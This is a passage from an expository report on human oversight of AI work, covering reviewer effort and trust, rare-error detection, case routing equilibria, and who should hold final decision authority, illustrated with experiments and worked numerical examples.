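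The effort formula can account for misplaced trust by using the error rate the reviewer believes instead of the true one. In the example with λ = 0.5, if the AI errs on 10% of cases but the reviewer thinks it errs on 5%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.25, uncaught errors rise from 5% to 7.5%, and total cost rises from 6.3 to 7.8. If the reviewer instead thinks the error rate is 20%, they check everything and total cost is 5.0. Excessive distrust lowers total cost here because the reviewer bears only a small share of the loss and would otherwise check too little.

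*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) centres on a model of how such misjudgements determine whether a more capable AI improves joint performance. Huang and colleagues find that when workers overestimate the AI, a wider range of them do harm by delegating. When they underestimate it, more of them work by hand, which reduces both the gains and the losses from AI.

The remedy depends on the cause. Telling reviewers the AI's true error rate corrects misplaced trust but does not address split stakes. To separate the causes, an experimenter would need to know the AI's true error rate, what reviewers believe it to be, how much effort they make, and how many errors that effort normally catches. Most experiments measure only some of these.

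### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment by Dell'Acqua from the early 2020s, varied the AI's accuracy. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for a post that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answer for each one. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

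He randomly assigned recruiters to a perfect AI, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and the recruiters practised with feedback. The main results come from the last 32 applications, on which recruiters received no feedback. The figures below come from his estimates, which adjust for recruiters' characteristics.

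| AI assistance | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, which is on the edge of statistical significance.

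Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, which complicates the idea that they were falling asleep. Those with the weaker AI took longer than either group, perhaps because they had to resolve more disagreements with it. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, didn't differ clearly between the groups.

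In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, Jason Collins (2024) points out that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters. The averages in the table imply that, per 100 applications, the recruiters overturned roughly 18 of its correct recommendations and only 8 of its wrong ones. The effort formula leaves out the mistake of overturning correct recommendations, which did more damage here than inattention. With the 75% AI, helpful and harmful overrides roughly cancelled out.

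Collins also notes that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as percentage. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the numbers.

The experiment shows that people work differently when they receive a different AI with a different description. It can't show whether they were sensible or careless to spend less time, because Dell'Acqua varied neither the bonus nor the time allowed. In his theoretical model, the recruiter chooses between accepting the AI's signal and making the effort to be certain. Joint accuracy in that model falls and then rises as the AI improves. But the recruiter chooses to give up accuracy for less work, so the fall is a net loss only if the employer cares more about accuracy than the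 recruiter does.

### When errors become rare

A reviewer whose AI errs on 1% of cases is looking for a rare target. Psychologists have studied this kind of search for about two decades, mainly for airport security and medical screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the fraction of targets people missed.

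The effect also appears among specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's ordinary workload, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases as a single set, in which cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in this set. The images were the same in both settings, so harder cases can't explain the difference. But pressure and interruptions may differ between a working day and a test session, so rarity might not explain the whole gap.

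People could miss more targets for two reasons. Their *sensitivity*, or ability to tell targets from everything else, could fall, or their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target, could rise. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while sensitivity showed no reliable change.

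A higher criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. To minimise expected losses, a reviewer should flag a case when the evidence favours an error by a factor greater than

(share of cases without an error ÷ share with one) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If false alarms and misses are equally harmful, this factor is 1 when half the cases contain an error and 99 when 1% do. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the factor is 1 when 1% of cases contain an error. People make a mistake if they adjust for how rare errors are but not for how harmful a miss is. We can't tell how often that happens from the combined results, which measure how far people shift but don't compare that with the best shift for each task.

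For AI review, this means the catch rate can depend on the AI's error rate as well as on the reviewer's effort. As the AI errs less, a reviewer may spend as long reading each output as before and still approve a larger share of the wrong ones. More errors would then go uncaught at low error rates than the effort formula predicts.

Some misses look more like lapses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can get into the habit of answering too quickly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those who miss more when targets are rare, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

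The problem may be smaller in ordinary work than in the laboratory, though. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people received feedback after every case, and that feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Many reviewers at work never get immediate feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Most of this research involves finding objects in images, so it is only indirect evidence about people who check an AI's reasoning or code.

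### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments on what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. Participants were given seven puzzles that tend to prompt a quick but incorrect answer. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others, at random.

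People consulted the chatbot on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct advice 93% of the time and its wrong advice 80% of the time. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% right when it was wrong. Average confidence rose from 65% to 77% even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

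The 80% figure applies only to people who chose to ask, and they may have been the least sure of their own answers. It also doesn't show that they were careless, because someone who had found chatbots reliable could sensibly have expected this one to be reliable too. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers, which fits misplaced trust.

A later study in the series added payment for correct answers and feedback after each puzzle. With these changes, participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Payment gives people a reason to check the advice, and feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes. Because the study introduced both together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from extra effort and how much from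 corrected trust.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and people could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In another, showing the AI's answer automatically reduced the rate from 35% to 1%.

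One of these experiments also measured confidence and varied the stakes. In the paid version, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| No AI, stakes | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, no stakes | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
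| AI available, stakes | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI reported confidence of about 74, so on average their decision to answer matched their beliefs, but they gave the correct answer only 17% of the time. This points to misplaced trust more clearly than Shaw and Nave's results do. Stakes also reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice, from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six, so some of the reliance responded to incentives.

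Neither set of experiments shows how often people accept errors from an AI whose record they know. The researchers made the AI wrong far more often than a deployed system would normally be, and participants could do little to check its answers except think again. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a more favourable setting, a competitive quiz in which 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Misleading AI suggestions led players astray in only 1.5% of the relevant cases, while players failed to use correct suggestions in 3.7%. The players' expertise and strong wish to win may both have helped, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

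### A test that separates effort from lapses

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment that measured effort and missed errors separately. The reviewer was an AI model that checked financial statements drafted by another AI and could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its effort was the number of lookups it made, with nine needed to check every line.

The researchers first limited how many lookups the reviewer could make. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These results give the catch rate q(e) directly. The first lookup raised it far more than any later one, and each later lookup added eight or nine percentage points on average.

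They then compared the share of errors the reviewer missed at the effort it chose with the share this curve predicted. A lapse would have produced more misses than predicted. The difference was −3 percentage points (95% interval −15 to 10), so lower effort was enough to explain the misses, although the test could have failed to detect a modest lapse. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line that showed the figure was wrong, it corrected the error.

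The same method could work with people. An experimenter would first fix how long reviewers spend on each case, then let them choose the time themselves, and compare the results. Reviewers may well do worse than their curve predicts, because a tired reviewer can look at a wrong figure and not notice the error.

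## When routing and effort settle into a stable arrangement

A reviewer's effort depends on how often the AI is wrong in the cases they receive, and the coordinator chooses those cases. By sending only risky cases, the coordinator can keep errors fairly common in the review queue even when the AI rarely errs overall. The coordinator's choice also depends on the reviewer's effort, because sending a case to someone who barely looks at it wastes money. Each therefore adjusts to the other, and the arrangement lasts only if these adjustments settle down.

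### Why reviewing fewer cases can sustain effort

In the earlier invented example, an uncaught error costs 100, the reviewer bears half of that, and the reviewer's effort equals five times the AI error rate. Sending a case to review costs 0.5. Easy cases make up 80% of the total. The AI errs on 0.5% of them and on 8% of the rest, so its average error rate is 2%. The reviewer can't tell the two groups apart, so puts the same effort into every case.

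| Cost per case | Effort | Sending to review | Reviewer's effort | Uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Review everything | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Review the risky fifth | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.36 | 1.62 |

Reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing, because a reviewer who expects errors in only 2% of cases catches a tenth of the errors. When the reviewer receives only the risky fifth of cases, they put four times as much effort into each and catch 32% of all the AI's errors.

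Reviewing a fifth of the cases instead of all of them saves 0.73, of which 0.40 comes from sending fewer cases rather than from changes in effort. Selective routing raises effort when reviewers can't judge each case's risk themselves. If they could, and adjusted their effort to it, the total cost of reviewing everything would be about 2.01, and almost all of selective routing's remaining advantage would come from the saved sending cost.

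Without a signal of risk, the gain disappears. Reviewing a random fifth would leave effort at 0.1 and cost 2.07, slightly more than no review. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* tests one such signal for organisations that buy work from AI providers. The buyer runs a quick, cheap check on everything and uses the results to decide where to spend money on accurate inspection. On question-answering and code-generation datasets, this did better than schemes that don't adapt.

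### Solving for both choices at once

So far the coordinator has picked a fixed group of cases. A coordinator who responds to the reviewer will send a case to review if the loss it prevents exceeds the cost of reviewing it. For a case with error risk ε, that means εeL > F + ke²/2, so the coordinator reviews every case whose risk exceeds

t = (F + ke²/2)/(Le).

With the numbers above, the threshold t is lowest, at about 3.2%, when effort is around 0.3. It rises to 5.5% when effort is 0.1, because the reviewer catches too little, and to the same level when effort is 1, because each check takes too long.

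The reviewer chooses how much effort to make based on the average risk of the cases that arrive. Suppose the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 20%. If the coordinator starts by sending every case for review, the average risk is 10% and the reviewer's effort is 0.5. The coordinator then does best to send only cases with a risk above 3.5%. Removing the cases below that threshold raises the average risk in the queue to 11.75% and effort to 0.59, which moves the best threshold to 3.8%. After another round or two, neither effort nor the threshold changes noticeably. Effort settles at 0.60, and the coordinator sends 81% of cases for review. The total cost is 6.1 per case, compared with 10 for the AI alone and 6.75 for reviewing everything.

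The next table gives the result for AIs with lower top risks, again with risks spread evenly from zero.

| Highest risk | Effort | Threshold | Share reviewed | Product of slopes | Review stops if effort falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 3.8% | 81% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 3.2% | 68% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 3.4% | 31% | −0.16 | 0.11 |
| 4% | 0.19 | 3.6% | 10% | −0.22 | 0.16 |

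Review ends when the highest risk falls below about 3.7%, because the reviewer would then put too little effort into even the riskiest cases to make sending them worthwhile. If the reviewer bore the whole loss, review would remain worthwhile down to about 3.2%. Between those two figures, review ends only because the reviewer bears just part of the loss.

The product of slopes shows whether the arrangement is stable. One slope is how much the threshold moves when effort changes slightly, and the other is how much effort moves when the threshold changes slightly. In the first row, a fall of 0.01 in effort lowers the threshold by 0.036 percentage points, which lowers effort by a further 0.0009, or 9% of the original fall. If the product is between −1 and 1, each round of adjustment is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies away. If it is negative but above −1, effort and the threshold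 overshoot slightly in alternate directions as they return to their stable values.

All four rows pass this test, but the test covers only small disturbances. The last column shows how far effort can fall before the coordinator stops using review altogether. With a top risk of 20%, effort would have to drop from 0.60 to below 0.03. With a top risk of 4%, a drop from 0.19 to below 0.16 is enough. As the AI improves, the arrangement stays stable in the technical sense, but smaller lapses in effort can end it. Abandoning review also does less harm. With a top risk of 5%, the cost per case is 2.45 at the equilibrium and 2.50 with the AI alone.

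Having no review is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a reviewer who didn't check. With a top risk of 5%, though, it lasts only until someone experiments with review. If the reviewer received a trial batch of the riskiest cases, nearly 5% would contain errors, the reviewer would respond with effort of about 0.25, and review would be worthwhile again.

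The coordinator can do a little better by anticipating the reviewer's response instead of reacting to it. With a top risk of 20%, the best threshold is then 7.3%, almost twice the equilibrium level. The reviewer sees 63% of cases and makes an effort of 0.68, and the total cost falls from 6.1 to 5.9. Some of the cases the coordinator holds back would be worth reviewing by themselves, but including them would lower the average risk in the queue and so reduce the reviewer's effort. This outcome is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one side, the leader, chooses with the other side's response in mind, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each side takes the other's choice as given.

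### When both sides must meet one target

In these calculations, each side's best choice depends on what the other does, but the range of choices it may make is fixed. For example, the reviewer may choose any effort from 0 to 1 whatever the coordinator does. If both must meet a common accuracy target, each side's permitted choices also depend on what the other does. The equilibrium is then a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, a set of permitted choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by switching alone to another choice that is still permitted given what the others are doing.

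Suppose an organisation requires people to catch at least 40% of the AI's errors, and all cases are equally risky. The fraction caught is the share of cases reviewed multiplied by the reviewer's effort. Once the target is met, the coordinator wants to send as few cases as possible and the reviewer wants to check as lightly as possible. If the coordinator sends 80% of cases and the reviewer's effort is 0.5, they meet the target exactly. This is an equilibrium because neither can cut back alone without missing the target.

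Sending half the cases with effort of 0.8 is also stable, and so is sending all of them with effort of 0.4. The three arrangements catch the same number of errors, but with the costs used above, reviewing costs 1.40, 1.85 and 1.30 per case respectively. A shared target can therefore make a wasteful division of the work just as stable as an efficient one.

Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, trace the concept to the economist Gérard Debreu, who introduced it in 1952. The standard result they report guarantees at least one equilibrium under four conditions:

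- Each party has a permitted choice whatever the others do.
- The permitted choices form a bounded range without gaps, including its end points.
- This range shifts gradually, without jumps, as the others change their choices.
- Each party's cost varies continuously, and as a function of its own choice it has a single valley, with no second dip elsewhere.

Without bounds on the choices, there may be no equilibrium. If one party always wants to match the other, and the other always wants to be one unit ahead, both will keep raising their choices forever. Delegation avoids this problem because effort and review shares can't exceed 100%, but it can easily break the theorem's other conditions. In the 40% example, a coordinator who sends only 30% of cases leaves the reviewer with no permitted choice, since even full effort would miss the target. A reviewer who can only check fully or not at all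 has no options in between. An equilibrium may still exist in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

A unique stable arrangement requires a stronger condition, usually *strong monotonicity*, which roughly means that each party's marginal cost responds more to its own choice than to everyone else's. It isn't enough for each party to have one clear best choice. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) notes that the condition also depends on how strongly the parties affect one another.

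Even then, the guarantee covers only one type of equilibrium. *Linear convergence in time-varying generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (2023) states that strong monotonicity ensures exactly one *variational* equilibrium, in which every party faces the same penalty for meeting the shared limit (*An asynchronous distributed and scalable generalized Nash equilibrium seeking algorithm*, 2020). Other equilibria may also exist.

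An example from Facchinei and Kanzow, restated here as a budget problem, shows the difference. Two teams share one unit. One team wants all of it, the other wants half, and each team's loss is the square of its shortfall. Any split that gives the first team between a half and the whole, and the second team the rest, is an equilibrium, because neither team can take more or wants to give any back. The only variational split gives three quarters to the first team and one quarter to the second, leaving each a quarter short. If the second team's loss counts double, the variational split becomes two thirds and one third. For a coordinator and a reviewer, the "unique" answer would likewise depend on how the organisation weighs the reviewer's fatigue against its own budget.

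Some economists doubted that such a problem was a game at all. Tatsuro Ichiishi objected in 1983 that each player needs to know the others' choices before knowing which of its own are allowed. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that the equilibrium can still be useful for designing rules. In their telecommunications example, a single decision maker calculates the equilibrium and sets the transmission power on every line accordingly. Their reply applies only partly to delegation, because an organisation can set the share of cases it reviews but can't set reviewers' effort in the same way. The equilibrium must therefore also describe what reviewers will actually do.

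The equilibrium framework in *Who Should Do What?* is of this generalized kind. Its theoretical guarantees also cover how the collaboration changes as AI develops. In numerical experiments, the approach improved overall performance under limits on accuracy and cost. These results support the method for people who respond to AI as the model assumes, but evidence from people is needed to establish whether reviewers respond that way.

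### What can upset the balance

A single learner that improves steadily reaches a choice that is at least locally the best. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that this isn't guaranteed when several learners affect one another's results. In the two-way adjustment above, both sides also knew the AI's error rates and the coordinator knew the reviewer's effort. Real coordinators and reviewers have to learn these things, and the learning can go wrong.

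A reviewer might estimate the AI's error rate from the errors they find. With a top risk of 20%, the AI is wrong in 11.9% of the cases in the queue at equilibrium, but a reviewer at effort 0.60 finds errors in only 7.1%. If the reviewer mistakes 7.1% for the true rate, effort falls to 0.35. They then find errors in 4.2% of cases, and effort falls to 0.21. If the coordinator keeps sending the same cases, effort keeps falling towards zero although the AI has not changed. The reviewer can avoid this by allowing for missed errors, which requires information from outside the review, such as cancers found between screening rounds.

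Learning is also slow when errors are rare. With a top risk of 5%, the reviewer at equilibrium finds an error about once every 110 cases, and could take weeks to notice that the AI had become better or worse. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* includes this kind of delay in a model of human-robot teams. People begin with an inaccurate idea of what the robot can do and adapt only partly as they watch it. The robot accounts for this when deciding whether to act in a way that reveals its abilities.

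Slow learning does more harm when a model update is abrupt. Suppose an update, or a move to harder work, raises the top risk from 5% to 20%. If the reviewer's effort and the coordinator's threshold stay where they were, 8.0% of all cases end in an uncaught error, compared with 4.3% at the new equilibrium. This assumes that the coordinator's risk scores are correct from the first day. If they are out of date too, many of the newly risky cases won't reach a reviewer.

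Reacting quickly does not fully solve the problem, because a coordinator can mistake bad luck for a change in behaviour. Suppose the top risk is 5%, as before, and the coordinator re-estimates effort after every 100 reviewed cases. Even with effort at its equilibrium level, the reviewer has a 41% chance of finding no errors in a given hundred. A coordinator who relied on that result alone would conclude that the reviewer had stopped checking, and would end review.

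A better approach is to change the routing in proportion to the strength of the evidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) compares a policy that keeps updating its estimate of the AI's quality with five other strategies given the same information. The updating policy was the strongest general-purpose choice across different levels of AI quality. Specialised rules of thumb performed well when conditions stayed constant, so an organisation whose AI rarely changes might reasonably prefer a simple fixed rule.

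### How an AI's speed changes the outcome

How fast a machine adapts can also determine which equilibrium people reach. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this with a simple continuous game. Twenty people each moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on both the person's action and a hidden action by the machine. The machine repeatedly adjusted its action, at one of seven speeds, to reduce a different quantity.

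People ended up near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium, with the person as leader, when it adapted fast. The Stackelberg outcome was better for the person. People reached it because the bar they saw after moving the mouse already included the fast machine's response, so by looking for the shortest bar they took that response into account without knowing that the machine existed. With a slow machine, the bar showed only the effect of the person's own mouse movement.

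Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same shift when both sides controlled two quantities. They recruited 30 people online for each version of the game, which used a circle in place of the bar. On a scale with the Nash equilibrium at −0.25 and the human-led equilibrium at +0.25, people settled near the Nash equilibrium when the AI adapted slowly, near zero when it adapted at a medium speed, and near the human-led equilibrium when it adapted quickly. People's costs fell as the AI adapted faster, while the AI's cost was lowest at the medium speed.

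Another 30 people saw a small map of the costs around their current position, which moved them towards the Nash equilibrium. The map showed what each nearby move would cost if the AI stayed still, so it is a good guide when the AI adapts slowly but a poor one when it adapts quickly. At the medium speed, people's costs rose. Isa and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the map when they struggle to anticipate the AI's reactions.

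A machine can also take the lead. In another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine followed a rule that linked its action to the person's. It tried two slightly different versions of the rule and moved towards the one with the lower cost for itself. Over repeated rounds, the outcome shifted to the machine's ideal point, which left the person worse off. People were still responding well to the costs they saw, but the machine had learned to influence those costs.

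These games differ greatly from reviewing an AI's work because the players received continuous feedback on a task lasting seconds and didn't have to look for errors. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports a similar physical experiment with 20 people and an assisting robot, in which the robot's estimate of a typical participant's costs settled within about 20 seconds. A reviewer who finds one error in 110 cases learns far more slowly.

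The mechanism could still matter if routing software reacts quickly to reviewers. In the example with a top risk of 5%, a reviewer who cut effort from 0.21 to 0.15 would raise the coordinator's threshold from 3.4% to 4.1%, and the share of cases sent to review would fall from 31% to 18%. If the software made that change within days, the reviewer might notice that lighter checking leads to a lighter workload. The reviewer would then be leading and the coordinator responding, which would give the reviewer an incentive to skim. The effort formula leaves out this incentive. Setting the threshold in advance and changing it only at announced dates would keep the coordinator in the lead, but the threshold would respond more slowly to real changes.

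### When the AI learns from the people it advises

Another feedback loop arises when developers train each new version of an AI on decisions that people made with help from the last one. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, model this loop as a curve showing the quality of people's assisted decisions at each level of AI quality. The next version is better if people improve on the AI's advice and worse if they make it worse. Quality stops changing at a *stable point*, where the assisted decisions and the AI's advice are equally good.

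If the curve is continuous, at least one stable point exists, and there may be several, some better than others. A company could settle at a poor one without knowing it. For example, a hospital that trains its AI to match doctors' diagnoses and then scores it on that match can't tell from the score whether the AI and the doctors are both drifting away from the truth. Repeated delegation may similarly lead to one of two long-run outcomes for human skill.

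To estimate part of the curve, Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem because its correct answers are known. Participants chose from 18 items with different weights and values to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The analysis covers 1,289 people, who had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from one of six AI models whose solutions were worth between 72% and 92% of the best possible value.

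People without AI reached 90.9% of the best possible value. With the weakest AI they reached 89.4%, far above the 72% that AI reached alone. With the strongest AI they reached 92.6%, not clearly different from the 92% it reached alone. A company that started anywhere in the tested range would therefore probably end up at about 92%, slightly better than people alone.

The stable point could have been higher. People sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the AI's, even though the screen showed both values. Automatically keeping the better of the two would have raised the curve, most of all for the best models. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made the same kind of harmful override.

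The study gives little support to the idea that people work less hard beside a better AI. Time spent on each problem showed no clear pattern across the six models, and people reported similarly high effort with and without AI. Bonuses had no detectable effect on performance either, which averaged between 88.6% and 90% whether people earned no bonus or up to 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. But Sühr and colleagues varied the bonus only for people working without AI, so the result doesn't show whether payment would make people check advice more carefully. Solving a puzzle with a suggestion on the screen is also more engaging than looking for rare mistakes in finished work.

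The 92% figure is an extrapolation from a single round. Sühr and colleagues trained the six models on optimal solutions rather than people's answers, so no model learned from decisions an earlier model had influenced. Models trained on human answers might make different mistakes, which people might correct more or less often.

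## Who should have the final decision, and when a less reliable AI is better

In the arrangements considered so far, a person who reviewed the AI's work also made the final decision, but some organisations leave that decision to the AI. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI in three fields, describes clinicians who make the final decision themselves and finance staff who must explain the system's decisions to customers. Letting the AI decide makes full use of its answers, but it may give people less reason to gather information.

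Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this trade-off in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They adapt a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which a boss and a subordinate both look for good projects. In their version, an AI does the boss's searching.

### The model

Suppose a company is filling a post. Before anyone investigates, the candidates look alike, and some would be so bad that leaving the post empty is better than choosing blindly. Three outcomes matter:

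| Choice | Value to the company | Value to the hiring manager |
|---|---|---|
| Company's favourite | B | βb |
| Manager's favourite | αB | b |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The alignment parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in the error-detection formula.) If α is 0.9, the company gets 90% of its best payoff from the manager's favourite. If β is 0.5, the manager gets half of their best payoff from the company's favourite.

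The order of moves is as follows:

1. The company gives the final decision to the manager or to the AI.
2. The manager chooses an effort e, at cost g(e), and learns what the candidates are worth with probability e.
3. The AI learns the same thing with probability E, at no extra cost. Whichever side lacks the final decision can report its findings to the other, and the reports are verifiable.
4. The side with the final decision chooses.

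Everyone knows the AI's capability, E. In the basic model, the AI either correctly identifies the company's favourite or has no answer, so E measures how often it has an answer, which is different from the accuracy 1 − ε used earlier.

A manager with the final decision picks their own favourite if they can identify it, and otherwise follows the AI. The expected payoffs are then

- company: eαB + (1 − e)EB
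- manager: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e).

If the AI has the final decision, the manager's findings matter only when the AI has no answer:

- company: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e).

The manager raises effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. This happens where

- g′(e) = (1 − βE)b if the manager decides
- g′(e) = (1 − E)b if the AI decides.

The manager puts in more effort when they have the final say because they can always act on what they learn. With E at 0.8 and β at 0.5, learning the candidates' worth gives the manager an average gain of 0.6b if they have the final say and 0.2b if the AI does. The difference disappears when β is 1, since the manager then doesn't mind whether their own favourite or the AI's gets the job.

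The manager puts in less effort as E rises, whoever has the final decision. Under AI authority, this is because a better AI overrides the manager more often. Under human authority, it is because a better AI gives the manager a better fallback if they have learned nothing.

Experiments with people support the first of these effects. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) found that, in a laboratory delegation game, participants in control put in more effort than was worthwhile, while many subordinates put in too little. Participants often kept authority when giving it up would have earned them more. However, both sides were human, and people may react differently to an AI that can overrule them.

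### A worked case

Suppose effort e has a cost of e²/2, with b = B = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. Effort is then 1 − 0.5E if the manager decides and 1 − E if the AI does.

| AI capability E | Effort, manager decides | Effort, AI decides | Company's payoff, manager decides | Company's payoff, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | – | 0.900 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.819 | 0.756 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
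| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.924 | 0.952 |

Human authority beats AI authority until E reaches 0.875. But using the AI at all is worse than having none until E reaches about 0.889, and by then the AI should decide. So in this case the company should never combine an AI with a manager who has the final say. (Readers who go to the paper will find the expression (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B for the benefit of AI over human authority. It is a difference between two marginal benefits, so it can't be used to find these thresholds.)

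Whether a mediocre AI hurts the company depends heavily on how good the manager is alone. With b = 1, a manager without AI makes an effort of 1 and always succeeds, so adding an AI can only hurt until it is very good. With b = 0.6, the manager alone succeeds 60% of the time and the company's payoff without AI is 0.54. Adding an AI with E = 0.5 and leaving the manager in charge raises the payoff to 0.68, and the payoff keeps rising as the AI becomes more capable. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds whenever the manager alone would succeed less than about 69% of the time. The switch to AI authority still comes at E = 0.875.

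The table also counts only the company's payoffs. Including the manager's satisfaction and effort changes the results for the original case. An AI is then worth having from E = 0.72, and the manager should keep the final decision at every level of E, because getting their own favourite is worth 0.5 to the manager and lowers the company's payoff by only 0.1. Whether the manager's preference should count depends on the reason for it. It is fair to count it if the manager has to work with the new colleague every day, but not if they prefer people of their own background.

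### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues classify AI systems by who should decide and whether the company gains from a better AI.

| | A better AI helps the company | A worse AI can help the company |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Replacement | Unreliable |
| Person decides | Augmentation | Antagonistic |

Replacement AI is close to perfect, so the loss of human effort hardly matters. Augmentation AI is weaker and is used alongside people whose aims are close to the company's and whose effort changes little when the AI improves. The case with b = 0.6 is an example of augmentation.

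The company always prefers a higher E if α is low enough, because the manager's choices are then worth little to it. It also does so if

g′(e) / [g″(e)(1 − e)] ≤ 1,

where e is the manager's effort when the AI decides. The left-hand side compares what the company loses through lower effort with what it gains from extra answers, on the assumption that the manager and company agree completely. With effort cost e²/2, the condition holds as long as the manager's effort is no more than a half. A better AI is therefore most likely to do harm where people were working hard and mostly succeeding without it.

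Unreliable AI is the type that has attracted attention, because the company deliberately uses a less capable system than it could. Stanford HAI describes an ideal level of reliability at which the AI fails often enough to keep people alert. The worked case has no such level, because the company's payoff falls and then rises as E increases. The best choice is therefore either the most capable AI available or none.

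A more reliable AI can leave the company worse off if the manager's effort drops abruptly at some point instead of declining smoothly. Suppose the manager either investigates fully, at a cost of 0.2, or not at all, with the other numbers as in the original case. When the AI decides, the manager gains from investigating only if E is at most 0.8. At 0.8 the company gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Just above 0.8 the manager stops investigating and the payoff drops to about 0.8. It doesn't return to 0.98 until the AI has an answer 98% of the time. A company offered an AI that has an answer 90% of the time would therefore do better to limit it to 80%.

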